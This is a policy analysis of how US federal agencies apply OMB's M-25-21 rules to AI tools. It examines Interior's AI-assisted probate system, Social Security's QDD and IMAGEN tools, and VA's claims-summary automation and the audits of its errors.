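An agency can pilot a high-impact tool on real cases without meeting all seven practices. The pilot must be "of limited scale and duration", and the Chief AI Officer must certify it. The agency must apply the practices where practicable and, when possible, let people who may interact with the AI opt in or out. OMB sets no maximum number of cases or months. It is uncertain whether a claimant "interacts" with software that reads their medical records, so claimants may not be offered that choice.

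The exemption could matter a great deal. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of the AI uses with a known status were in a pilot or had not started.

For a tool already in full use, the Chief AI Officer can waive a practice only after assessing the risks in writing and concluding that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it.

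This standard's wording seems no more permissive than that of the Biden administration's M-24-10, which let officers waive a practice on the same two grounds. Langevin, however, considers this standard more permissive.

Agencies also had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memo, to document that they had put the seven practices in place. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. OMB can ask for the documentation, but the memo sets no penalty for an agency that keeps using a noncompliant tool.

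M-25-21 was still in force in autumn 2026. OMB's later memo on buying language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), refers agencies back to M-25-21's requirements. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security adopted a directive in September 2026 that lets its Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's rules. Those waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply to high-impact AI, but critics doubt that this will restrain the department much.

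### What agencies have reported

Each year, agencies must give OMB a list of their AI uses and publish most of it. For 2025, they listed 3,611 uses and classed 445, about one in eight, as high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). VA had 215 of the 445, more than any other agency. Brookings, which also counted 445, found that 17 of SSA's uses, about half of that agency's list, supported service delivery and benefits processing.

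These figures count tools, not people or decisions, so a plan that never went ahead can count as much as a tool that handles thousands of claims a week. The list can also leave out detail about ordinary office software, because OMB lets agencies report some common uses of commercial AI collectively, including writing first drafts and summarising "the key points of a lengthy report". A high-impact use must have its own entry, but an agency that decides an off-the-shelf summary tool is not high-impact might mention it only in a general line.

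Agencies listed 110 AI uses that were presumed to be high-impact but determined not to be, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that many agencies justified this by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision, and she called the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, thought it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision-making process at all.

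Most existing uses that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 kept a high-impact label after the test changed. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses that appeared in both the 2024 and 2025 lists. Of those flagged in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it, more than half of the 32 because of the "principal basis" criterion. Another eight uses gained the label. The comparison doesn't cover new tools, which agencies classify for the first time under the current test.

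Brookings also found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in full operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. The safeguards may still have been in place, since an agency may have tested a tool and left the box blank. But even a complete entry reveals little about human review, because OMB's nine questions about safeguards, most of them multiple choice, cover matters such as testing, training, fail-safes and appeals, but not who checks the output or what that person reads.

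Some agencies filled in the gaps around the April deadline. FedScoop questioned 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. VA said it had complied, and published answers to the nine questions for its 90 high-impact uses in full operation. It had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. The State Department's two remaining high-impact entries had no information about an appeal process.

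The Department of Energy instead removed the label from two general-purpose Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records management system. Those changes may well be correct, since a general office assistant is not usually a principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated lists.

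FedScoop relied on what agencies reported about themselves and did not test whether the safeguards worked. Its article gave no results for Interior or SSA.

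## How does Interior keep people in charge of AI-assisted probate files?

Interior lets software read the papers in a probate file but requires probate staff to check the results. A judge or attorney decision maker at the Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) still decides who inherits. This should catch many mistakes about the documents in a file, but it offers much less protection when a document or an heir is missing.

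The software is part of eNativeTrust, a cloud system that Interior also calls the Electronic Probate System. Interior prepared the privacy impact assessment in March 2026, while developers were still building the system, and launched the system on July 13. The launched version may therefore differ from the one the assessment describes. Interior has promised to review the assessment every year and update it if the AI's capabilities change.

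Before the launch, families had to visit an office or contact a call center, then exchange documents with Interior by mail. In April 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum complained to Congress about employees "at copying machines and licking stamps", according to FedScoop's *Interior still grapples with probate backlog even with AI assistance* (2026).

### A will's route to the judge

Suppose a man has died and his niece has his will. She signs in to the Family Portal, reports the death, uploads a scan of the will and answers questions about the family. The portal checks that she has filled in the required fields in the right format. She can then follow each stage of the case online.

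The scan goes to the Document Enrichment Engine, which converts it to text and uses AI to copy facts into data fields. Interior does not list the fields, but for a will they might include the man's name, the date he signed it and the people he named in it. Other AI tools label the document as a will, look for duplicates, compare the file with a checklist and make "triage suggestions", presumably about which cases staff should take first.

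A BIA probate specialist works on the case in a separate Specialist Portal and must check the AI's output against the will. If the engine read the niece's name as Maria instead of Marie, the specialist should correct it here. The engine then sends the validated data to eProbate Core, eNativeTrust's central database and case management system.

Once the specialist considers the file ready, it goes to OHA. The case record holds the will, the data and the results of the checks, such as a note that no documents are missing. The judge decides whether the will is valid and who inherits under it. OHA staff are authorized users of the system, so the judge can presumably open the scan and read the will. The judge would have good reason to do so if relatives were fighting over the will, but may find the fields on the screen sufficient if nobody disputes it.

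Other offices use the data after the judge's decision. Interior lists generating probate orders and updating land titles among its uses for the personal information in the system. It does not say that AI does either task, and an ordinary template could fill in the names. But if the template takes the names from eProbate Core, a mistake the specialist missed could end up in the order the judge signs, and then in the title records.

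### What Interior promises

The Department of the Interior describes the AI's outputs as advisory. Probate staff must check every output against the source documents before they use it or add it to the case record. The AI may not adjudicate cases, and the system does not score people or make automated decisions about them. At the launch, the department promised "full human oversight and decision-making authority".

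These promises go further than M-25-21 requires, but they are much more modest than what Secretary Burgum reportedly proposed a year earlier. Jacob Malcom, a former Interior official, paraphrased Burgum's remarks to western governors in *Insights from the Western Governors' Association 2025 meeting* (2025). By his account, Burgum said Interior would build bots that had read every case in probate law and use 1,000 of them to resolve the backlog. Malcom warned that such bots might invent facts or case law.

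The launched system looks more like the ideas in FedScoop's *Interior exploring AI use to address probate backlog in tribal communities* (2025). In that article, an Interior spokeswoman said AI might search several databases to find people, detect altered documents and check that a file was complete before it went to OHA.

Interior is less careful in describing who decides. Its assessment attributes heirship determinations to "authorized probate personnel, including review by" OHA, which sounds as though BIA staff name the heirs and a judge reviews their work. Under Interior's regulations, the judge or attorney decision maker names the heirs. The assessment's wording has no legal force, but it could mislead a new employee about who has that authority.

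### Where the assessment contradicts itself

Interior gives two accounts of what the AI does. In a passage about the public notices required by the Privacy Act, it refers to "document classification, summarization, and inference". In the section on AI risks, it mentions only classifying documents, detecting missing evidence and generating completeness indicators.

Summaries are much harder to check than labels, so if the system writes them, the section on AI risks should cover them.

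"Inference" is ambiguous. Engineers use the word to mean running a trained model on new data, in which case it adds little here. In ordinary English, it could mean working out from several documents that two people are father and daughter, which is close to the question the judge has to decide. Interior also states that the system's derived data "does not create new facts about individuals", which fits the engineers' meaning better. The passage could also cover features Interior plans to add, since it promised further enhancements at the launch.

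The list in the section on AI risks also omits extraction, the main job of the Document Enrichment Engine. Interior promises human review of all AI outputs, so staff should still check the extracted data. But the section deals mostly with labels and checklists, even though a wrong date of birth usually does more damage than a wrong label.

A second contradiction concerns the data the AI may use. In one place, Interior says that AI "may only operate on synthetic, masked, or de-identified data", meaning invented records or real ones with identifying details hidden or removed. Taken literally, this rule would make the engine useless, because its purpose is to find names and dates in real families' papers.

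Other passages suggest that Interior meant something narrower, that the AI reads real files but does not learn from them. In those passages, Interior bars developers from training models on real personal information and describes testing with synthetic, masked or de-identified data. It also says that the AI processes data inside the system but does not retain or reuse personal information.

Using invented examples protects families' privacy but may make the tool less accurate, because probate files can contain old, faded or handwritten documents that the examples may not resemble. A model that performs well on clean synthetic death certificates could do much worse on a worn carbon copy. Masked copies of real documents would make better test material, provided the masking did not hide the names and dates that the tool needs to read.

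The third problem is that the AI's "advisory" results become part of the official record. Interior adds completeness indicators and the validation status of documents to the case record because they "directly support heirship verification and case adjudication". Staff must review these results before they are added. Interior keeps probate case files permanently, so a mistaken note that a file was complete could remain in the record indefinitely.

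Keeping the note is better than deleting it because an heir who appears years later could see that the system had marked the file complete. But the heir would also want to know who approved the note and which documents that person opened. Interior's access logs fall under a different records schedule, which generally requires keeping them for only one to several years. An overlooked heir might discover the error decades later, when they can still petition to reopen the case but Interior has already destroyed the logs.

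### Accuracy, time and corrections

Interior describes how it checks the AI but gives no results. The checks include documented testing, comparisons with source documents and reviews by probate experts, during both development and maintenance. Interior does not report how many files it used for testing, how many errors it would tolerate or how often the engine misreads a date, so families cannot tell whether such errors are common or rare. Interior may still have these figures, because a privacy assessment does not have to include them.

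Interior also does not state how long a specialist should spend on a file, whether a second person checks a sample of the work, or whether the screen shows each extracted fact beside the page it came from. It does promise that users can trace outputs to the underlying records, but the assessment does not specify whether a specialist can trace a date with one click or has to search through 80 scanned pages for it.

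The system logs edits to personal information, but Interior does not mention logging corrections to AI output as a separate category. A useful log would keep the AI's original answer, the specialist's change and the reason for it. Suppose the engine extracts 10,000 dates in a month and specialists change 200 of them. Interior would know that specialists were checking at least some of the dates, and could look for patterns, such as frequent errors on certificates from one state. If specialists changed none, the log alone could not show whether the engine had made no errors or nobody was checking.

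It is also unclear what happens after a correction. In one answer, Interior says it will deal with problems through manual correction and process controls "rather than automated model adjustments". In another, it says it will refine the AI's logic, rules and checklists. Both can be true if developers make the changes by hand, but they would need to hear about the errors first. If a specialist fixes "Maria" without reporting the error, the AI could make the same mistake in another family's file.

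Families get no separate notice that AI has affected their case, because Interior says AI makes no decisions about them. The system is supposed to show users when they are using an AI tool. This might alert the niece as she uploads the will, but it would not inform an heir who never logs in.

### Is the tool high-impact?

The Department of the Interior stated on the web page for its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* that it has no high-impact AI. The statement was still there in August 2026, a month after the launch.

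Naming the heirs to trust land has a legal effect, so under M-25-21 the classification depends on whether the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. Interior can best argue that it isn't when the AI extracts data from documents. If a specialist compares the extracted birth date with the certificate, and the judge has the certificate too, the decision is based on the certificate and the extraction only saves some typing.

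The completeness check is harder to exclude. Sending a file to OHA is an action, and if staff send files mainly because the software reports nothing missing, that report is a principal basis for the action. Interior has also written that completeness indicators directly support adjudication, which helps the critics' case.

Interior could reply that the AI's output supports a decision but is not a principal basis for it, and that the judge normally takes sworn testimony before naming heirs. This defense is reasonable as long as specialists make their own inquiries and judges hold hearings. It would fail if specialists stopped looking for heirs once the checklist was complete. Interior's repeated assurance that a human reviews everything does not settle whether the AI's output is a principal basis under OMB's definition.

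Without the high-impact label, Interior could stop the testing and expert reviews it describes without needing a waiver.

In April 2026, Burgum told lawmakers that Interior was using AI to analyze probate cases and find missing documents. Outsiders would normally look for such a tool in the department's AI inventory, but FedScoop could not find an entry that explicitly covered it, and Interior did not respond to its request for comment. FedScoop's *Interior launches electronic system for Native American property probate processing* (2026) reports that the inventory still had no entry for the probate system when it launched.

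The tool should have had an entry in the inventory by July 2026. The Department of the Interior says the inventory covers both current and planned uses, and Burgum had already talked publicly about AI for probate in May 2025. The omission may still have an innocent explanation. A broader entry might cover document processing across several programs, or the inventory might predate the decision to use the tool.

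### The missing older daughter

Suppose a man who owned 3 percent of a parcel of trust land dies without a will or a surviving spouse. His son, born in 1985, reports the death and lists two children, himself and a sister born in 1988. The son does not know that their father had an older daughter, born in 1979, who grew up with her mother's relatives on another reservation. Her birth certificate names him as her father, but nobody has uploaded it.

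The checklist requires a birth certificate for every child listed in the family history. Both certificates are in the file, and the engine extracts the names and dates correctly. Following the procedure, the specialist compares each name and date with the original, finds no mistakes and accepts the system's assessment that the file is complete.

The law makes this omission especially harmful. The father owned only 3 percent of the parcel, and for interests under 5 percent the default rule gives everything to the oldest eligible child, to stop the ownership from splitting further. The son therefore receives the whole 3 percent, which should have gone to his older sister (assuming she is an eligible heir). If their father had owned 30 percent and the law had divided it equally, leaving her out would still have been unjust, but two-thirds of his interest would have gone to the right people.

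Neither of the listed children is likely to find the mistake. The son made it honestly, but he benefits from it. The younger sister has little reason to study the file because she inherits nothing under this rule, whether or not there is an older sister.

The small amounts can also discourage people from looking. If the parcel earns $2,000 a year in rent, a 3 percent share brings in $60. Families can pay between $20 and $85 for a single document, according to GAO's *Many American Indian and Alaska Native Families Wait Years*, a summary of a report on Interior's probate process. Proving who the older daughter is could cost more than the share earns in a year.

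Checking the AI's output against the source documents cannot reveal the missing daughter, because both list the same two children. The specialist has to look beyond the file. Interior plans to compare information with tribal records and old probate files, which software might do better than people. If the man's mother died in 1995 and her probate file lists three grandchildren, a search could flag the third name. That depends on whether Interior has digitized the mother's file and whether the daughter still uses the same surname.

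State birth records could also reveal the third child. The Bureau of Indian Affairs has an agreement with Alaska for easier access to vital records, which it considers essential for preparing Alaska Native probate files. Staff would need to search for every birth certificate that names the man as father, because requesting certificates only for the two listed children would just confirm what the file already contains.

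A tribal employee might know the family or find the daughter in the tribe's own files. Under a BIA pilot program, the Comanche Nation's probate coordinator, Sunny Walker, searches tribal members' files every day for birth and death certificates. Walker was working on 20 cases. At Pine Ridge, three employees had more than 1,500 cases between them, a former tribal chairman said in Buffalo's Fire's *Great Plains tribal leaders press BIA over probate backlog and staffing shortages* (2026). With more than 500 cases, an employee who tried to clear them all in a 2,000-hour work year would have less than four hours for each, including the time spent tracking down documents and relatives.

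The hearing notice is another chance to catch the omission, even though OHA will not mail one to the older daughter. GAO notes that co-owners of the land must also receive notice, and they are often relatives. A cousin might read the notice, see only two children listed and call OHA. Someone might also recognize the man's name on the public notice and tell the daughter.

The judge has the last chance to find a missing heir before issuing the order. At the hearing, the judge can ask the son under oath whether his father had any other children, including any with someone other than his mother. The son might say no and believe it, but an aunt at the hearing might remember a baby born in 1979. This can work even if no document in the file mentions the child, but it requires a hearing, a judge who asks even though the system has marked the file complete, and somebody in the room who knows the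 answer.

If nobody speaks up, the daughter can only seek a rehearing, appeal, or petition to reopen the case, and she can't do any of these until she learns of the decision.

The same error could have happened with a paper file, since specialists have always depended on what relatives tell them. AI adds the risk that a specialist sees the word "complete" and stops asking about the family. Interior could reduce this risk with little effort by having the system display "all documents for the listed children received" and then prompt the specialist to explain how they checked for other children.

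### Fewer people to ask the question

Interior is introducing the system with far fewer people available to hold hearings. GAO reported on December 1, 2026, that probate hearings fell by 90 percent over the last decade, while OHA's probate staff shrank by 70 percent. Officials blamed the drop in hearings on a shortage of staff such as paralegals and legal assistants.

Staff numbers don't fully explain the drop in hearings. If OHA has 30 percent of its former probate staff and holds 10 percent of its former hearings, each remaining employee supports about a third as many hearings as before. Perhaps the office lost the people hearings depend on most, or judges are deciding more cases without hearings. For the older daughter, a drop in the number of cases decided would mean that her father's case waits in line, though a judge may eventually ask about other children. That question may never come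 up if judges are deciding more cases from the file.

The delays begin before a case reaches OHA. GAO found that preparing most cases takes about four years, up from about two in 2013, and adjudicating them takes another year. Burgum has said that a whole case takes about eight years on average. Both figures could be right, since a few cases that have lasted decades would raise the average without changing how long most cases take.

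Interior's AI mainly speeds up the preparation of probate files. If it works, OHA will receive files faster but have no more judges or paralegals to handle them. The backlog could shift from the BIA to OHA, which would then be tempted to skip hearings for files that look complete.

The size of the backlog is uncertain. GAO counted about 55,000 cases in 2026, but in April Burgum told Congress there were about 43,000. Timing doesn't explain the gap, because that same month Olivia Steve, a BIA regional director, estimated 54,000 to 55,000 outstanding cases nationwide, as Buffalo's Fire reported, citing Native Sun News Today. NOTUS's *An ‘Egregious’ Backlog* gives earlier totals, including one from the Congressional Research Service.

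| Date | Cases | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | About 19,000 | GAO |
| Start of fiscal 2024 | Over 32,000 | Congressional Research Service, in NOTUS |
| May 2025 | 48,000 | Burgum, in NOTUS |
| April 2026 | About 43,000 | Burgum, in FedScoop |
| April 2026 | 54,000 to 55,000 | Steve, in Buffalo's Fire |
| 2026 | About 55,000 | GAO |

These totals probably do not all count the same thing. The total for May 2025 is 16,000 higher than the total for the start of fiscal 2024, in October 2023. GAO found that Interior opens an average of 3,800 new cases a year, which would have added only about 6,000 over that period even if Interior had closed none.

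The fall from 48,000 to 43,000 is also hard to believe if both figures count the same cases. With 3,800 new cases arriving, Interior would have had to close about 8,800 in roughly a year. That is possible, but Steve cited as an achievement that a team at the Fort Berthold Agency had helped close 335 cases in about three months. Burgum's figure may leave out some cases that the larger figure includes, such as those already at OHA or those decided but still awaiting distribution. This is a guess, because neither figure came with a definition. GAO's total is the better one to use for now, since the BIA's own regional director gave nearly the same number.

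The uncertainty will make it hard to judge whether the AI is helping. If Interior reports next year that the backlog has fallen to 38,000, the number will mean little unless Interior also explains what it counted and how many closed cases it later had to reopen.

GAO wants Interior to develop a workforce plan, assess the funding it needs for key probate positions and adopt a strategy for cases that have stalled for decades. But staffing across Indian Affairs, the part of Interior that includes the BIA, fell from 7,470 in January 2025 to 6,624 in July, according to GAO's *Indian Affairs* (2026).

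The administration's 2027 budget request would cut the BIA's main probate line from $17.1 million to $8.1 million, and its line for OHA from $7.1 million to $6.9 million (Department of the Interior, *Bureau of Indian Affairs*, 2026). It also funds temporary "surge" work on probate and "performance-driven incentive programs". Interior does not define performance. If it means the number of files closed, a specialist who spends an afternoon looking for an older daughter will fall behind a colleague who accepts the completed checklist.

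## What do Social Security and Veterans Affairs leave to the reviewer when AI prepares a claim?

Social Security and VA both leave a person to make the disability decision and to find anything the software missed. This may require reading the records that the software was meant to save them from reading. Auditors examined VA claims for high blood pressure and found faults in almost half of the automated summaries and errors in about a quarter of the decisions. There is much less public evidence about Social Security's tools.

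### How Social Security picks out likely approvals

Social Security's first tool works before an examiner has seen any medical evidence. Suppose a 58-year-old roofer applies for disability insurance and writes on the form that he has pancreatic cancer. The Quick Disability Determination (QDD) model scores his application. The model draws on application forms from millions of past applicants, according to the agency's AI inventory (Social Security Administration, 2024). A high score means approval is very likely and that the medical evidence should be easy to get.

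The score moves the roofer's claim up the queue at the state Disability Determination Services (DDS), but it proves nothing about his health. The examiner still has to obtain the pathology report and decide, usually with a medical consultant, whether he qualifies. If he wrote "pancreatic cancer" when he had pancreatitis, the records should show the mistake.

A claim with a low score waits in the ordinary queue rather than being denied, so the model's most likely mistake delays the applicant's decision. An examiner who knows that a model predicted approval might read the records more generously, but SSA's required reviews of approvals give it a good chance of catching that.

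Examiners are poorly placed to notice who the model leaves out. SSA hired the research firm Abt Associates to check the model for bias. According to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence, Emerging Technology, and Disability Benefits* (2025), Abt found that most QDD cases involved cancer and that Black and Hispanic applicants were underrepresented, but did not settle whether the model was biased. The gap could come from the mix of illnesses, unequal access to a diagnosis, or the way people fill in the form. An examiner who handles one claim at a time can't tell which of these is the cause.

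### What IMAGEN shows the examiner

Once the medical records arrive, some state examiners can use IMAGEN, short for Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation. Suppose a school bus driver with kidney disease, diabetes and depression has 900 pages of records. IMAGEN turns the pages into searchable text as they come in. The examiner can then look for a diagnosis, a pathology report or a lab result, and the search recognizes synonyms and abbreviations, according to a newsletter quoted in Social Security News' *IMAGEN How Skeptical I Am* (2021). The tool also organizes and displays medical visits, reports and lab results, as ACT-IAC's *Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation (IMAGEN)* describes. (ACT-IAC is a nonprofit that brings together government and the technology industry.)

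IMAGEN can also suggest "listings" for the examiner to analyze. These are conditions that SSA considers severe enough to qualify an adult without asking what work they could do. For the bus driver, IMAGEN might suggest the listing for chronic kidney disease.

The examiner must then compare her records with each requirement of that listing. If she doesn't meet them all, she may still qualify, because her conditions together may prevent her from working. The examiner and the consultant must work out what she can do through a full working day, and then whether she could do her old job or another one. Lab results help very little with that. The most useful sentence in the file may be a counselor's remark that she sleeps through most afternoons, which the examiner would find only by thinking to search for it or by coming across it while reading.

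A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. The driver may never have had the test, the scan may be too faint for the software to read, or the DDS may never have obtained the record. An examiner who reads the file page by page has a better chance of noticing a reference to a specialist whose records are missing than one who only types in search terms.

The consultant faces a similar problem. A consultant who opened only the pages that the examiner had found through IMAGEN would be assessing a selection, and might not know it. Published descriptions of IMAGEN focus on examiners and include little about what the consultant sees.

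SSA wants the software to do more. Since October 2024 it has had almost $2 million from a federal modernization fund to improve IMAGEN and its case processing system. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* lists real-time feedback for adjudicators among the aims, along with flags on potential problems in the reasons they give for a decision. This reverses the usual arrangement, since the software would check the examiner. It could catch a denial that ignores a treating doctor's opinion. An examiner could also learn to add a sentence that clears the flag without reading the opinion again. (SSA already uses a similar tool, Insight, on draft hearing decisions, which the next section covers.)

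The fund, ACT-IAC and the task force give no error rate for IMAGEN. SSA's quality reviews generally find state decisions accurate, but the task force points out that reviewers work from the file the examiner assembled. They would have trouble noticing that a record was missing if nobody had requested it.

SSA has also published an AI strategy, an inventory of its AI tools and a plan for complying with M-25-21. According to its web page *Super intelligence at Social Security*, the strategy covers business value, workforce skills, technology and data, and oversight. The agency now calls AI "super intelligence" and says it has used it for more than 20 years, so the term evidently includes ordinary predictive models.

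### What a VA rater sees and signs

VA's Automated Decision Support tool compiles summary sheets for raters from the veteran's claims folder and federal records. IBM works on it under a $485 million contract, The War Horse reports, and it now covers more than 170 diagnostic codes, the numbers VA gives to medical conditions.

Suppose a Navy veteran claims compensation for diabetes. VA presumes that diabetes resulted from Agent Orange if the veteran served in certain places, including waters within 12 nautical miles of Vietnam. VA's software looks up the dates and location of the veteran's service and shows the rater which requirements the claim satisfies. VA also uses AI to fill out the memos on toxic exposure that many such claims need, according to U.S. Medicine's *AI Helps VA Decrease Claims Backlogs; GAO Warns of Unintended Consequences*.

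The rater decides whether the diabetes is connected to military service, how disabling it is on a scale from 0 to 100 percent, and when payments should start. The software does much of the work on the first question, but the percentage depends more on medical judgment. VA says the tool does not make decisions and will not deny a claim.

In the first version of the automated process, software also took over the Veterans Service Representative's first step, so the rater could be the first person to examine the evidence. This saves time but removes someone who might have noticed a missing record.

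### Sixty claims for high blood pressure

VA began the project in December 2021 with veterans who already received compensation for high blood pressure and wanted a higher rating. It chose this condition because the rules depend on numbers. The software pulled blood pressure readings and medications from the records into a summary sheet, and the rater had to work out the veteran's predominant, or most common, reading.

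The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project* (2023) used two random samples of 30 claims from the project's first 183.

| | December 2021 to May 2022 | June to September 2022 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in the sample | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Deficient summary sheets | 11 (37%) | 17 (57%) | 28 (47%) |
| Inaccurate decisions | 8 (27%) | 8 (27%) | 16 (27%) |

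VA had encouraged the auditors to look at more claims because it had revised the search engine. The samples are too small to show that the sheets got worse, but they show no sign of improvement.

Some errors were easy to spot. One sheet gave a veteran born in 1959 a blood pressure reading from 1902, and listed several oxygen levels as blood pressure. Others were nearly invisible, such as missing readings or emergency room readings with no note of the circumstances. The software also failed to recognize duplicates, which matters when the rater is looking for the most common result. If a veteran has two high readings and three lower ones, but the sheet lists each high reading twice, the high readings seem to be in the majority.

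The auditors mainly blamed confusing instructions for the 27 percent error rate in decisions, so the rate does not measure how often a bad sheet misled a rater. A project leader had emailed that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim, while VA's manual called for three readings at a VA examination. When VA later reviewed 35 automated cases that raters had decided on a single reading, 27 needed correction. The auditors also had no comparison group of ordinary claims.

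VA told the auditors there was "no direct link (or causation)" between the technology and the accuracy of decisions. One of the auditors' cases makes that hard to accept. A sheet listed two readings from a VA medical center, one of them high enough for an increase, but omitted a third from the same day that was not. The third reading was in the veteran's treatment records, but the rater apparently used only the two on the sheet and granted the increase. This omission favored the veteran, but another could just as easily hide a high reading.

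The sheet carried a warning that it did not check every source and that the rater had to. For example, it could not draw on a viewer that raters use to read records from VA, the Defense Department and private doctors. Raters told the auditors there was still a risk that they would decide claims from the sheet alone.

VA's lawyers relied on the same duty to read everything. They saw little risk in deciding a claim on one reading, because the rater must "meticulously review all evidence" whatever is on the sheet. But the sheet saves little time for a rater who does that, and the auditors concluded that the sheet did not reduce the reading burden. VA reported that the automated claims took 25.1 days, compared with 61.3 for traditional ones, though some of that difference may have come from giving the project's claims priority.

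VA's internal checks missed nearly all of this. Its reviewers examined 167 of the 183 claims and reported that the summary sheets were 100 percent accurate. A contractor later examined 37 sheets and found errors in all of them. A project leader suggested that the internal reviewers lacked expertise in automation. Regular quality reviewers, who check the decisions rather than the sheets, had looked at only three of the 183 claims and found no errors.

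VA objected that the auditors had judged a prototype from a newly formed office. The objection is fair, and the results are weak evidence of how well the current system reads records. VA has since made improvements, and the VA Office of Inspector General closed all four of its recommendations, the last two on December 17, 2025, which means the auditors accepted VA's actions. The closure notice does not include a new error rate.

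### Accuracy since the audit

More recent figures cover VA claims in general, whether or not the tool was used. At the April 2026 hearing, VA put its accuracy at over 94 percent, while Representative Tim Kennedy cited 83 percent, according to Government Executive. Both can be right, because VA's figure is per medical issue, while Kennedy's is per claim, and a claim is wrong if any part of it is wrong. If a claim has three issues and each has a 94 percent chance of being right, the whole claim has about an 83 percent chance of being right, assuming the errors are independent.

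Neither figure can show whether automated summaries help. To find out, VA would need to compare similar claims decided with and without them, and have reviewers start from the original records. Jason Anderson, a former rater who used the tool until 2025, told The War Horse that it was "really hit or miss". Anderson could process more claims with it but often had to find what it had missed.

Quality specialists check three to five claims per rater each month. Suppose faulty summaries cause a rater to miss something important in 2 percent of claims. A specialist who reviews four of that rater's claims a month would see about one such claim a year, and would recognize it only by looking beyond the summary.

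GAO has not published an error rate of its own for the tool. In July 2026 its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, called a human in the loop "vital" and warned that the way generative AI works could make errors hard for users to detect. Thomas also reported that VA had not yet carried out two recommendations from 2021 on training claims processors, one of which concerns evaluating whether the training works.

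### Survivors' claims with no reviewer

VA has automated more of the process for death benefits. When a veteran dies of a service-connected condition, the surviving spouse, children or parents may qualify for monthly payments. VA's rule-based software can process such a claim from the application through the payment and letter without human involvement. Any claim it cannot grant goes to a person.

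Under this design, the software can approve a claim but only a person can deny one, which is where the claimant has most to lose. The software can still pay the wrong amount. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined 160 of roughly 8,100 automated approvals from September 2023 through August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but nine had errors that affected payments. In some cases the software had not verified that the claimant was eligible, or had linked the death to military service without medical evidence.

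The auditors' best estimate was 418 such errors, or about 5 percent, and $6.7 million in improper payments. Because nine cases were too few for a reliable estimate, they reported the lower limits instead, at least 2 percent and $2.7 million.

The difference between the 5 percent and the 27 percent for blood pressure claims, where a human rater decided, does not show that removing the human helped. The software handled only claims that fit its rules and left the harder ones to staff, and the two audits counted different kinds of errors.

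The notices were far worse than the payments. None of the 160 decisions listed the evidence as VA's rules require, and 145 letters left out findings in the claimant's favor, which bind VA in later decisions. An analyst had reported in April 2020 that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. VA closed the report that month without changing anything, and the auditors were still finding similar errors in late 2025.

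VA's checklist for reviewing automated decisions did not cover most of these problems. VA replied that the checklist for manual claims is meant to catch variation between employees, which software does not have. That is a good reason for the checklists to differ, but software also repeats its mistakes, so reviewers still need to check whether the letter meets legal requirements. VA maintains that the decisions comply with the law, though it agreed to revise the checklist and improve the letters.

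The PACT Act of 2022, which expanded benefits for veterans exposed to toxic substances, required VA to explain how its modernization plan would incorporate certain principles, including that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that claims processors should keep making the decisions to grant benefits. VA's lawyers considered these principles aspirational and concluded that VA could still pay some survivors automatically. The auditors objected that VA had not told Congress about these automatic payments in its plan.

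### Four points of comparison

The two agencies' tools differ in ways that affect how easily a reviewer can disagree with them.

| | Social Security | VA disability claims |
|---|---|---|
| Is the source page one click away? | IMAGEN searches the records, but its published descriptions do not mention links from results to pages. | The rater can open the claims folder, but the audit does not describe links from the summary sheet to pages. |
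| Does the tool suggest an outcome? | In part. QDD predicts approval, and IMAGEN can suggest a listing. | In part. Screens show which requirements a claim satisfies, but do not propose a rating. |
| Does anyone record disagreement? | Published descriptions mention no such record. | The sheet stays in the folder, so a later reader can compare it with the decision. |
| Do speed targets apply? | SSA is pressing for shorter waits. Published descriptions give no time limit for reviewing IMAGEN's output. | VA's secretary wants every claim decided in 30 to 40 days, and VA has required overtime. |

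The first point probably affects daily work the most. A rater who can click on a blood pressure reading and see the doctor's note can check it in seconds. Finding the visit in a long file might take ten minutes, and a sheet can list dozens of readings.

VA has considered a tool that would go much further than IMAGEN. Its 2025 inventory included Smart Ratings Recommendation, which would propose a rating for the claims processor to review and approve. A VA spokesman told The War Horse that the department had paused the project indefinitely. The tool would have changed the rater's job from choosing a percentage to deciding whether to reject one. IMAGEN leaves more to the examiner, who still has to test the suggested listing against the records and can consider others.

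VA has had trouble getting staff to explain why they disagree with other claims software. Employees overrode it a dozen times without proper justification, leading to over $67,000 in wrongful payments and medical costs, according to FedScoop's *VA OIG*, an article on an inspector general's report. But overriding software is sometimes right. In November 2023, the VA Office of Inspector General (2025) received an allegation that the calculator in VA's rating software gave inaccurate results for several combinations of disabilities. A rater who sees a wrong result should override it and write down why, to justify the payment and alert the developers.

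The pressure for speed is more visible at VA. In 2025 it raised mandatory overtime for claims processors from 20 to 25 hours a month, and Anderson described working early on both weekend mornings to complete those hours.

### Medical records and legal papers

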